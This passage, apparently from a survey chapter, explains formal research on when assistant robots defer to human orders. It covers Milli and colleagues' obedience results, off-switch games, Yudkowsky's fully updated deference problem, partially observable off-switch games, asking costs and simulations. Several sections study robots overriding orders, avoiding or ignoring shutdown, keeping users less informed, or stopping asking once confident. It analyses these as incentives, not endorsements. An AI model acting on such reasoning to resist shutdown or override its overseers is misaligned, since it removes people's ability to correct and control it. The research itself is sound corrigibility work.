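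A weaker condition is enough for A. For any given distance, the probability that the estimate is farther than that from θ must tend to zero. Suppose the estimate is within ε of θ and every action's feature vector has length at most B. The robot then misjudges the value of each action by at most εB. It may overrate the action it picks by that much and underrate the best action by that much, so its choice is at most 2εB worse than the best. This loss disappears as ε shrinks. Larger errors become ever rarer, and since rewards are bounded, their contribution disappears too. The robot only needs to get the direction of θ right, because doubling every weight does not change which action is best.

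The result for obedience also requires that two actions are almost never exactly tied for best. If they are tied, even a tiny error in the estimate makes one look better, and the robot may replace an optimal order with an equally good action. The person is no worse off, but obedience falls. When ties are that rare, the gap between the best action and the next best eventually exceeds 2εB in almost every round, so the robot identifies the best action.

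The posterior mean converges to θ in well-behaved cases. Milli and colleagues require the prior to put some probability on the true θ. For continuous θ, the prior must instead give some probability to every region around the true value, however small. Different values of θ must also lead to different patterns of orders, since otherwise the robot could not tell them apart, however many orders it received.

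The theorem implies that a robot eventually gains more from its freedom when it works for a worse decision-maker. If the owner in the example is right only 60 percent of the time, A tends to 0.8 instead of 0.4. But her orders carry less information, so the car learns more slowly. In round 3, A is 0.096, half the figure for the more reliable owner. By round 21 it is 0.451, which is above the 0.398 for the more reliable owner but still just over half its own limit. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same pattern.

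Obedience can also rise over time. In the first round, the car with 30 percent cautious buyers and a noise level of 4 obeys only orders to keep its speed, which make up 55 percent of first orders. Its owners are right 62 percent of the time, so its obedience rises to 62 percent in the long run. The prior makes the car disobedient before it has learned much about its owner, and learning makes it more obedient. Obedience falls if the robot starts out trusting orders more than it will once it knows the person well, as a robot with an even prior does.

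### Why only a rational person is always obeyed

Milli and colleagues also prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. The proof that it always obeys a rational person is simple. If the robot knows that the person is rational, each order rules out every value of θ for which another action would have been better. The latest order is therefore best for every remaining value of θ, and so also best on average, which is why the robot obeys it.

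For the other direction, suppose the best robot always obeys. Then A is zero in every round. Since A tends to the average loss from her mistakes, that loss is also zero, so her orders are optimal with probability 1.

This second half requires that orders reveal θ. Suppose the car's owner tosses a coin to decide what to order. Her orders then give the car no information about her preferences, so if it started with an even prior, it stays at even odds. Both speeds are worth zero in expectation, and a car that obeys in a tie obeys every order, even though she is as far from rational as she could be. The result that worse decision-makers leave more to gain also fails when orders are random. The car would eventually gain almost 1 per trip with an owner who is right 51 percent of the time, but it gains nothing with one who is right exactly half the time.

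The theorem is about whether the robot obeys for ever, so a designer cannot use it to predict how soon the overrides will start. With an even prior and two options, they can start in round 3. A robot with more features to learn about may take much longer to become confident enough to override anyone.

### Hearing an order is not the same as deferring

In the off-switch game, a robot can do worse by deferring to a fallible human than by deciding alone, because it chooses whether to defer before she answers and, if it defers, must accept her answer. In the repeated game, the robot hears the human's order before it chooses what to do. It can use that information even when it disobeys, so the best robot never does worse for having heard the order.

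We can put both games on one scale by comparing three robots that face the same decision. One decides alone, without hearing the person. Another promises in advance to do whatever she says. A third hears her and then does what it thinks best. The incentive to defer, D, is the value of the promise minus the value of deciding alone. A is the value of hearing her and then choosing freely, minus the value of the promise. So if I is the value of hearing her and choosing freely, minus the value of deciding alone, then

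D = I − A

If the robot's posterior is correct, I is never negative, because a robot that hears her can always ignore what she says, and A is never negative, because the robot can always obey. D is negative when the freedom to disobey is worth more than the information in her answer.

In round 3 of the 80 percent example, the first two orders agree 68 percent of the time. When they do, the odds are 16 to 1 that the owner prefers the speed she ordered twice, so a car that chooses that speed without waiting for the third order earns 0.882 on average. If it promises to follow the third order, it earns 0.6, so D is −0.282. The third order has no value to the car in this case, because one order cannot outweigh two, so I is 0 and A is 0.282. If the first two orders disagree, the car cannot tell which speed she prefers. It earns 0 on average by deciding alone and 0.6 by promising to follow the third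 order, so D and I are both 0.6 and A is 0. Averaging A over the two cases gives 0.68 × 0.282, which is the 0.192 from before.

In Neth's hotel example, the term I was also zero, because Rob would have made the booking no matter what Alice said. D was therefore entirely the loss from giving up the freedom to disobey.

A robot that stops asking for orders also stops learning what its owner prefers. Suppose the car could choose before each trip whether to ask its owner for an order it must obey, and considered only the current trip when choosing. It would ask until one speed was two orders ahead and then never ask again. At that point it has a 1 in 17 chance of being wrong about her preference, and if it were wrong, it would stay wrong. A car that must hear an order on every trip could also be wrong after two orders, but later orders would correct it in the long run. A car that also considered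 future trips would value what it could learn by asking, so it would keep asking for longer.

The repeated model assumes this safeguard, since the robot cannot avoid hearing orders. But the person cannot enforce an order. If a car overrides its owner, she can only give another order in the next round. Hadfield-Menell describes orders in this model as purely informative, because they change the robot's beliefs but not the state of the world. The thesis uses a different model for the off-switch game, where the human's own actions, such as pressing a switch, can change the world.

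In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed repeated play as future work. They also warned that their results depend on the switch being the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Past orders are one such source, and in the example two of them were enough to make D negative.

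### How different robots treat the first order

Calculating a full posterior can be very expensive in a complex environment, so Milli and colleagues also consider estimating robots that use something simpler than the posterior mean. They compare three estimates of θ:

- The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the value of θ that makes the orders most probable. It takes no account of how common each preference was to begin with.
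- The *most probable estimate* is the value of θ with the highest posterior probability, so it does take the prior into account.
- The *posterior mean* averages over all values of θ, so it also takes account of how strongly people hold each preference.

In the 80 percent example, all three lead to the same decisions because the prior is even and both types of owner have equally strong preferences. With other priors, their decisions can differ from the first order onward. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot of this kind obeys a noisily rational person's first order, the maximum likelihood robot does too. The other robots may override a first order that the maximum likelihood robot would obey. Milli and colleagues omit the examples that prove this to save space, but the car example can be used to construct them.

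Suppose the noise level is 4 and the owner's first order is to slow down. In the earlier market, 30 percent of buyers are cautious, and the gap in value between going slowly and keeping speed is 2 for everyone. In a second market, the groups are the same size, but the cautious buyers value going slowly 4 more than keeping their speed, while the others value keeping their speed only 1 more than going slowly.

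| Estimate | Equal strength of preference | Cautious buyers care more |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Obeys | Obeys |
| Most probable | Overrides | Overrides |
| Posterior mean | Overrides | Obeys |

A cautious owner is more likely to order the car to slow down, so the maximum likelihood robot concludes in both markets that this owner is cautious. The probability that she is cautious is only about 0.41 in the first market and 0.42 in the second, so the robot that uses the most probable estimate keeps its speed in both. In the second market this is a mistake. Slowing down gains a cautious owner 4 and loses any other owner only 1, so by the posterior mean, obeying is worth about 1.09 more on average than keeping the speed.

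The maximum likelihood robot's extra obedience also has a drawback. In the first market, keeping the speed is the better choice on average, and the robot loses 0.34 by slowing down. Milli and colleagues still see an advantage in a robot that gives people the "benefit of the doubt" early on, before it has had much chance to learn.

The proof assumes that some θ makes the ordered action the single best one. Multiplying θ by 10 makes the gaps in value ten times as large, so a noisily rational person chooses the best action more reliably. As θ is scaled up, the probability of the order keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so there is no maximum likelihood estimate after one order. Milli and colleagues therefore put an upper limit on the length of θ. If the limit is high enough, the best-fitting θ gives the order a probability above one half, which makes it more probable than any other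 action. For a noisily rational person, the most probable action is also the most valuable one, so the robot obeys.

The same reasoning applies to later orders. If a single θ could make every order so far the best choice in its round, and the limit on θ's length is high enough, the fitted θ can make all of those orders highly probable together. The maximum likelihood robot therefore keeps obeying until it receives an order it cannot reconcile with the earlier ones. In the snow, the second order may already contradict the first, but a robot with ten features to adjust can usually reconcile many more orders.

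After one order, the fitted θ is as long as the limit allows, which amounts to assuming that the person hardly ever makes mistakes. The robot obeys her because of this assumption, not out of caution about how little it knows about her.

### Orders that no preference could justify

The maximum likelihood robot obeys a first order only if some θ could make it the best choice. Some orders fail this test, as in an example from Milli and colleagues with three actions and two features. Both features are −1 for the first action, 0 for the second and 1 for the third. The actions could be a car slowing down, keeping its speed or speeding up, with speed and engine noise as the features. An owner who likes the combination of more speed and more noise should want to speed up, and one who dislikes it should want to slow down. An owner who is indifferent to it is equally happy with all three actions, so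 keeping the speed is never the single best choice.

More generally, if θ can take any value, an action can be the single best choice for some θ only if its feature vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the actions' feature vectors. With one feature, only the two extreme actions are corners. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, which use ten actions and ten features, practically every action is a corner if the robot has the right features.

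Milli and colleagues conclude that a robot acting on any estimate of θ will never carry out an order that no θ makes optimal. In their own example, whether this holds depends on how the robot breaks ties. The θ that best explains an order to keep the speed makes all three actions equally good, so a robot that breaks ties in the owner's favour would obey. The tie disappears if speeding up changes both features by 2 instead of 1. At a noise level of 1, the best explanation of the order is then that the owner slightly prefers to go slower. With that preference she would give this order 35 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if she had no preference. The maximum likelihood robot therefore slows down when she tells it to keep its speed.

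If the robot's model is right, the owner has certainly made a mistake, because whatever she prefers, one of the other actions would have been at least as good, and better unless she is indifferent. The robot may still not know which one. But her order may be sensible if the model lacks a feature. Suppose she also dislikes changes of speed, and we add a feature that measures how far the car departs from its current speed. Keeping that speed is then the best choice for anyone who cares enough about a steady ride. A robot without that feature would override her from the first order on.

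## Proofs about who knows what, and what asking costs

In the repeated game, the robot hears every order, even when it has nothing left to learn from one. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether a robot would still have a reason to defer once it had learned all it could from people. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them decide. But it may do better by studying them until it knows what they want and then acting alone, at which point it no longer has that reason to defer.

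### The problem of fully updated deference

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has three candidate accounts of what people want, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI also believes that people's behaviour reflects whichever account is true, so if U₂ is right, people left to themselves will achieve something fairly good by U₂'s standard. The AI begins by pursuing U₁. When it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, it concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of one half each.

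Yudkowsky compares the AI's options without numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the AI scores 100 if it pursues the right candidate and 0 if it pursues a wrong one. A compromise between U₂ and U₃ scores 55 whichever of the two is right. People would score 60 on their own, and finding out which candidate is right would lower the AI's score by 5.

| What the AI does | Expected worth |
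|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing U₁ | 0 |
| Switches to U₂ alone, or to U₃ alone | 50 |
| Pursues the compromise | 55 |
| Shuts down and leaves the matter to people | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which is right and pursues it | 95 |

Without the last option, the AI would shut down, because people know what to aim for and it does not, even though it is much more capable than they are. People's advantage is larger when the candidate goals are many and very different, because any compromise among them then does badly. The last option removes this advantage even before the AI has learned anything, because an AI that can foresee learning the goal later already has a reason to avoid shutdown.

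Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned of a similar danger when a robot can learn from another source. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats deference as conditional on the robot having no such source, the robot's uncertainty being well calibrated, and the human being rational enough to learn from.

Yudkowsky argues that a designer cannot keep an AI deferential by making it believe that it can never find out which candidate goal is right. The AI has reason to defer to people only if it thinks their behaviour depends on which goal is right, and in that case it can learn the right goal by watching them. An AI whose uncertainty no evidence could settle would average over the candidate goals and act as if the average were its goal.

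### Whether a fully informed robot should defer

The 95 and the 60 in the table measure success by whichever candidate is right. If one of the candidates is exactly what people want, the AI serves them better by staying on, and switching it off would be a mistake. The AI might still reason badly from good starting beliefs, but a more capable AI should make fewer such errors, unless its developers prioritized effective action over accurate beliefs.

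In Yudkowsky's example, however, none of the candidates is exactly what people want, though what people pursue does fairly well by the standard of U₂ or U₃. The AI's model is therefore misspecified, and once the AI has learned everything it can, it is confident and wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that the problem would disappear if designers could write starting beliefs that reliably led the AI to what people value. But people who defend uncertainty as a safety measure have to admit that nobody has shown how to write such beliefs in a form that a real system could use.

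The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Russell objected that the AI could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out every better alternative from the start. He added that if they had ruled out the exact truth but included something very close to it, people would probably still be much better off than they would be through their own efforts. Yudkowsky granted that a rule for learning what people want is almost certainly simpler than a full description of it, so learning is progress towards an AI that never needs stopping. But he expects every rule anyone can currently write to end up far from human values, and an AI with such a rule would not let people correct it.

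Russell also asked what harm an AI could do if it only kept observing. If observing might do harm, the AI would have a reason to ask permission for that too. Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop observing once gathering more evidence would do more to hinder its goals than to help them, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it will protect itself in advance because it can foresee this. The post's author concludes that the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct.

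So designers still have to get the robot's learning right in the long run, even if the robot is uncertain about what people want. That uncertainty may be useful for a while, because a robot with much left to learn has reasons to ask, and designers can use that time to improve its model.

### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) covers the full range from a robot that has learned everything the human knows to the original off-switch game, in which the human knows everything the robot does, as well as her own preferences. It adds a first step to the original game, in which the robot and the human each observe something about the situation. The human is rational, and there is no penalty for answering. Garber and colleagues look for the best joint policy, the pair of strategies with the highest expected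 payoff.

They prove two results about the extremes:

- If the human's observation adds nothing to what the robot's own observation shows about the situation, some best joint policy has the robot never defer.
- If the robot's observation adds nothing to what the human's shows, some best joint policy has the robot always defer.

A robot that can work out exactly what the human has seen also knows how she would answer, so it can carry out her answer without asking. A human who can work out exactly what the robot has seen can make any choice it would have made, so the robot can leave the choice to her. Neither side needs to know the whole situation. Each result shows only that such a policy is among the best, so a robot that knows exactly what the human knows can defer or not, with the same payoff.

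Between the extremes, a robot may have a reason not to ask even a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues show this with a software assistant that has code for deleting some of a user's files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The code is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

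| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she says no. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she says yes. The user has version 2.0 half the time, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

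These are the best answers she can give without knowing the code type, but both are wrong for legacy code. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have earned 3, and allows it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. Asking about legacy code is therefore worth −0.5 on average, and running it without asking is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so D is −1.5. Both answers are right for modern code. Asking is then worth 2.5 and running the code without asking is worth 0, so D is 2.5.

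The assistant should therefore run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other joint policy does as well. The next table compares it with the alternatives, assuming the user knows when the assistant asks.

| When the assistant asks | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 |
| Only about legacy code | 0.75 |
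| Always | 1 |
| Only about modern code | 1.75 |
| Always, after telling her the code type | 2 |

A rational user who lacks the assistant's information can look to it just like a user who makes mistakes, but the two problems have different remedies. If the assistant can tell her the code type, it can leave every decision to her and they earn the full 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that a robot that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

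### More information can mean less deference

It would be natural to expect a robot to defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant of the same game. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, running the code loses on average whichever type it is, so she says no. If it starts with 2, she says yes. The assistant's best policy is always to ask, which is worth 1.

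If she can see the full number, always asking becomes worth slightly more, 7/6, because she can allow the code on version 1.1. But the assistant now does better by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. That policy is worth 4/3, up from 5/6 before. Her extra knowledge lets her always answer correctly about type B, by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 1.1. Those answers would be wrong for type A, so the assistant doesn't ask her about it.

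Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs asks before fixing them unless there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. Every user would benefit on average from fixes across the combined "some" and "many" cases, so the assistant stops asking in the "some" case, where some users would have refused.

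Even letting the robot send messages can make it defer less often. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which a robot that cannot send any information always defers, one with two possible messages can be made to defer arbitrarily rarely, and one with three always defers again. With the payoffs as printed, always deferring is just as good as rarely deferring when there are two messages, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie and the result holds.

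If both sides follow the best joint policy, more information never lowers the payoff, so the user does at least as well despite the drop in deference. But if she infers nothing from being asked, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

These examples prove that such reversals are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they happen in practice. They also note that the payoff may not include everything the user cares about, so a policy that maximises it may still avoid shutdown in ways she would object to. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on their game and adds a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options, so that the robot has a separate reason to keep the off switch working.

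### What a small asking cost does

Garber and colleagues assume, as in the original game, that answering takes the human no time or effort. In practice, she has to stop what she is doing, read the proposal and think about it while the robot waits.

Suppose Alice is rational and each question lowers her utility by 1, whatever she answers. Rob's posterior for the hotel's value to her is uniform from 10 − w to 10 + w, so he expects it to be worth 10. If w is above 10, asking prevents an expected loss of (w − 10)²/(4w), and D is that amount minus 1. The table shows what happens as Rob's posterior narrows.

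| Range of possible values | Chance that Alice would dislike the hotel | Expected loss that asking prevents | D with an asking cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| −20 to 40 | 33% | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| −10 to 30 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| −5 to 25 | 17% | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| −2 to 22 | 8% | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| 0 to 20 | 0% | 0 | −1 |

If questions were free, Rob would have some reason to ask in every row but the last, where it would be indifferent. With a cost of 1, Rob stops asking when w falls below about 18.6, even though it still sees a 23 percent chance that she would dislike the hotel. With a cost of 0.1, it stops when that chance falls to about 9 percent. So a robot can stop asking a rational person while it is still far from certain, which is Yudkowsky's point about evidence that is worth less than it costs.

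The cost of asking matters less when more is at stake. If every value is 100 times as large, as for a house, and a question still costs 1, Rob keeps asking until the chance that she would dislike the house falls to about 3 percent.

### Asking over many rounds

If Rob books the same hotel for Alice many times, one answer can serve for all the trips. With values between −2 and 22, asking saves her only 0.083 per trip, which is too little to justify asking for a single booking. But if she will make more than 12 trips, the total saving is greater than 1, which is enough to justify asking on the first trip. After that, Rob knows whether she likes the hotel and has no reason to ask again unless her tastes may have changed.

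They can also give a robot a reason to ignore a shutdown order. In the original game, the robot loses nothing else by switching off, because the game is over anyway. Suppose instead that Alice has 100 trips and that switching Rob off is permanent. Rob proposes a hotel that is worth −1 to her. She can only say yes or switch Rob off, and since she considers only the current proposal, she switches it off. Rob also knows of a second hotel, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. If Rob obeys, it earns nothing more for her. If it ignores the order, does nothing on this trip and proposes the second hotel on the next one, it earns her an expected 0.5 × 99 = 49.5.

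Rob has correctly understood that Alice does not want the first hotel, but she had no way to refuse it without switching Rob off. A third answer, "wait", lets her reject the hotel and leave Rob on. If a rational Alice who knows about the second hotel switches Rob off anyway, Rob can infer that nothing it might propose is worth having, so it gains nothing by resisting.

The solution weakens again if Alice makes mistakes, and she will probably make more when she has to judge a long plan instead of a single booking. Rob can reduce these mistakes by splitting the plan into small steps and asking about each one, but then the burden of answering grows with every step. Few people would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each cup. When questions are a burden, the best robot will usually take some steps without asking, though it may still stop when someone tells it to.

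### When the robot knows about a danger

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines costs with private information. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab will probably bring down the stack. The operator cannot see the damage. To her, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a fault, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow it.

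Asking costs 100, and if the operator treats the question as routine, she will say yes and asking will have changed nothing. In that case the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack probably falls. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she takes the question as a warning and stops the grab. The robot does not know how its operator would respond, but it should ask if it thinks the chance that she would stop the grab is above 100/840, or about 12 percent.

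Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. In the off-switch game it could also have switched itself off, which would have prevented the accident without a question, so the failure comes partly from the limited choices in the model. But any robot that has to warn people of a risk by asking still has a problem if it asks about everything, because people learn that its questions don't signal any particular risk.

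Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about the fault from accidents. Ninety percent of grabs with a faulty bracket end in a dropped item or a fallen stack. This never happens with a sound bracket, so she knows after the first accident that the bracket is faulty. The robot could instead ask her a question, at a cost. She ignores the question in the current round but takes it into account from the next round on. Tong shows that this is better than never asking when the robot is confident enough that she would stop a dangerous grab and future rounds matter enough, but does not settle whether it is also better than letting her learn from accidents.

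### Robots that avoid answers and robots that misread them

Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain robot may not defer to a person. The robot may not want to learn the person's preferences, and it may not learn them correctly.

Robots that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to know, and so can robots that use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Neth argues that designers might want such robots, since many people are cautious in these ways and may want their assistants to be too. But this part of the objection does not apply to the robots in the proofs so far, which maximise expected value with precise probabilities.

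Another part does apply to it. Exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, so Neth thinks a sensible robot should allow for the chance that its updating fails. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, Alice is rational, and Rob decides for itself after hearing her answer. If Rob has a probability δ of processing the answer wrongly and doing the opposite of what it should, listening is worth 40.5 − 41δ. Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should avoid hearing her answer if δ is above about 1.2 percent. A working off switch removes this particular problem, because Alice's answer then takes effect without Rob having to update.

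An automatic switch does not protect against a wrong answer. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may lie or be mistaken about what she wants. For an expected-value maximiser that must follow the answer it receives, these errors have the same effect as a constant error rate, with the same limit of 1.2 percent. Errors from different sources also add up. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time and Rob independently mishears 1 percent of her answers. If only one of these problems exists, Rob should ask her. With both, the answer Rob receives is wrong 1.98 percent of the time and D falls from 0.09 to −0.31, so Rob should not ask.

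A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when the question is more important, but a bad microphone mishears just as often. Rob can reduce these errors by asking three times and following the majority answer. If it mishears 2 percent of answers, independently each time, its error rate falls to about 0.12 percent and D rises from −0.32 to 0.45. This is worth doing if each question costs less than 0.15.

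A designer could also program Rob to assume that answers are never misleading. Neth points out that such a robot would do badly at tasks that require an accurate view of people, such as playing the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. Asking three times doesn't help either if Alice is deceiving herself, because she will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

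## Simulations of learning robots

The proofs show what a learning robot converges to, but not how fast it converges or what happens when it can only approximate its posterior. Researchers have studied both questions by simulating people whose preferences they know exactly.

### Ten actions and ten features

Milli and colleagues simulated an estimating robot whose owner has ten reward parameters, drawn from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run. In every round, the owner orders one of ten new actions, with a noise level of 2. Each action has ten features drawn from the same distribution as the parameters. The robot fits a maximum likelihood estimate to all her orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. Milli and colleagues have published a notebook that reproduces every experiment.

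With these settings, the owner orders the best of the ten actions somewhat less than half of the time. The best action is worth about 4.75 to her on average, compared with about 3.3 for the actions she orders and 0 for an action picked at random. It beats the second best by about 1.7, but at this noise level, such a gap makes her only 2.3 times as likely to order the best action as the second best, and she sometimes orders one of the other eight.

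Milli and colleagues graph their results without printing the values, but the settings determine where the curves level off. Obedience starts close to 100 percent, because nearly every first order is the best choice for some θ. Over the graph's 100 rounds, it falls towards the share of orders that are optimal, which is somewhat under half, so the robot ends up overriding most of its owner's orders. The owner is better off as a result, with the autonomy advantage rising from near zero towards what she loses by her mistakes, about 1.4 per round.

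The proof that A is never negative covers only a robot that uses the posterior mean. In the simulation, the simpler maximum likelihood robot also earned more than an obedient one.

### Why a noisier owner gains more, but later

In a second experiment, Milli and colleagues varied the noise level from 1 to 10 and measured A at several points up to round 500. As with the car owners who were right 80 and 60 percent of the time, A rose higher with a noisier owner but took longer to get there.

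Once the robot knows θ, it earns 4.75 per round no matter how erratic the orders it learned from were, so the limit of A is 4.75 minus the average value of the human's orders. The table gives approximate figures calculated from the simulation's settings.

| Noise level β | Average worth of her orders | Limit of A | Orders needed for the same accuracy (β = 2 counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
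| 2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 20 |

The gain comes later because noisier orders carry less information. The number of orders the robot needs grows almost with the square of β.

Even a rough estimate can let the robot do better than a poor decision-maker. Because the features are independent and equally spread, the robot earns a fraction of the best possible reward equal to the cosine of the angle between its estimate and the true θ. With an error of 30 degrees, it earns 87 percent. An owner with β = 2 earns about 70 percent by her own choices, so a robot acting on an estimate from earlier rounds does better than her once its error is below about 45 degrees. An owner with β = 10 earns only 19 percent, which the robot can match with an error of 79 degrees.

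The usual large-sample approximation puts A at 90 percent of its limit after roughly 100 orders at β = 2 and roughly 600 at β = 10. By round 100, the robot with the noisier owner (β = 2) gains more than 2 per round, compared with about 1.3 for the other. The noisier owner is therefore a disadvantage only in the early rounds, when the robot has received too few orders to improve on them much.

### A robot that chooses whether to ask

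Milli and colleagues' robot receives an order in every round, whether or not it needs one. Benavoli and colleagues instead simulated a robot that first learns from a person's choices and then decides whether to consult her again.

In one example, a robot learns how much butter a person likes in a risotto. She has a utility for every possible amount and compares amounts in pairs. In each comparison, she perceives the two utilities with independent normal errors, so she sometimes picks the amount she likes less. The robot starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole utility curves, in which similar amounts of butter tend to have similar utilities. It then uses her choices to narrow the distribution.

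The robot then considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. It can use the new recipe, keep the old one or defer, in which case she chooses between the two, again subject to error. Keeping the old recipe corresponds to switching off in the original game, except that its value need not be zero. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the results for the off-switch game also hold for this robot. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and never optimal if she makes errors and the robot is certain of her utilities. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, deferring is optimal when its expected value is at least as high as that of either other option.

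Suppose the robot is certain that the new recipe is worth 2 and the old one 1, and each of her errors has a standard deviation of 1. She would choose the new recipe 76 percent of the time, so deferring is worth 1.76, which is less than the 2 from simply using the new recipe. (If the robot valued both recipes equally, deferring would tie, an exception that the proposition ignores.)

Suppose the robot has the same two estimates but is unsure of the difference between them, with a standard deviation of 2. Deferring is then worth about 2.26, because she will often know that the new recipe is worse when the robot does not. If the other numbers stay the same, the robot should defer whenever the standard deviation is above about 1.28.

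Benavoli and colleagues also consider penalising the robot for each message, and conclude that someone who wants to keep supervising it should not do so.

### Four ways to compute the same posterior

The exact posterior takes a lot of computation, so Benavoli and colleagues used their 1,000 simulated people to test how much the robot's decisions depend on the approximation. They drew each person's utility curve from a Gaussian process with random smoothness and a random spread of values, and gave her errors a standard deviation of 1. The robot used four methods, listed here from least to most computation, to compute its beliefs from her 30 comparisons, and chose the option with the highest expected value.

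| Method | What the robot keeps | Does it ever defer? |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable estimate | One utility curve | No |
| Laplace approximation | The same curve, with a spread based on how quickly the fit worsens around it | Yes |
| Expectation propagation | A normal distribution fitted to the posterior's mean and spread | Yes |
| Skew Gaussian process | The posterior itself, including its lopsided shape, explored by sampling | Yes |

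The robot with a single curve used the new option in about half of the runs and kept the old one in the rest. Benavoli and colleagues found that, among the other three robots, the one whose method needed the most computation made decisions closest to optimal, but the differences were small compared with the effect of ignoring uncertainty altogether.

As expected, the first robot never deferred, because it treats its best estimate as the truth and the simulated people make errors. The robot that uses the Laplace approximation received the same 30 comparisons and has the same best estimate, but it does sometimes ask. The first robot acts as if it were certain because its method of computation discards the uncertainty, not because it has learned more about the person.

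The robot in Milli and colleagues' simulation also kept a single estimate of the human's preferences, and this shortcut did little harm. A robot can choose a good action from a single estimate, but it needs to know how uncertain that estimate is to decide whether another answer from the human is worth having. This robot never had to make that decision, and new orders kept correcting its estimate. If it could have turned off the orders, it could not have calculated their value.

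The experiment counts decisions, so it does not measure how much the simulated people lost when the robot failed to ask. Its percentages also do not predict how often a real assistant would defer. The robot with a single curve did nothing about half the time, whereas an assistant that proposed only actions it expected to be improvements would rarely prefer to do nothing.

The follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), reports the same experiment with the same pattern of results. It clarifies that the objection is to point predictions rather than to neural networks, so a network that also estimated its uncertainty would avoid the problem. It also corrects the formula for the person's choices. The comparison combines two independent errors of standard deviation 1, so its error has a standard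 deviation of √2 (about 1.41), not 1 as in the first paper.

### What to propose, and what a choice means

The follow-up also describes three rules for choosing which option the robot proposes. The first picks the option with the largest expected improvement, and the second also allows for the person's errors in judging it. The third, which Benavoli and colleagues call "corporate", picks the option she is most likely to accept. If she is rational and the robot knows her utilities, she accepts any improvement, so the third rule lets the robot propose a tiny one. The robot then serves her less well than it could, even though it defers to her every time, and it can make another proposal, so a company that charges by use would profit from the extra rounds.

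Forcing people to choose can also mislead a robot about their preferences. Someone may weigh two things she cannot trade off against each other, such as the cost of a refund and fairness to the customer. If the robot's designers make her pick one option anyway, she may pick differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot that assumes a single utility will treat these reversals as errors. It then has less reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake. If she could say that she cannot rank the options, the robot could learn two utilities instead of one noisy one.

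A person may also say "I can't tell" because she cannot perceive a small difference in value. Benavoli and colleagues model this case too, with a person who declines to choose whenever the two utilities are too close, and their conclusions about deferring stay much the same.

### Conditions built into the simulations

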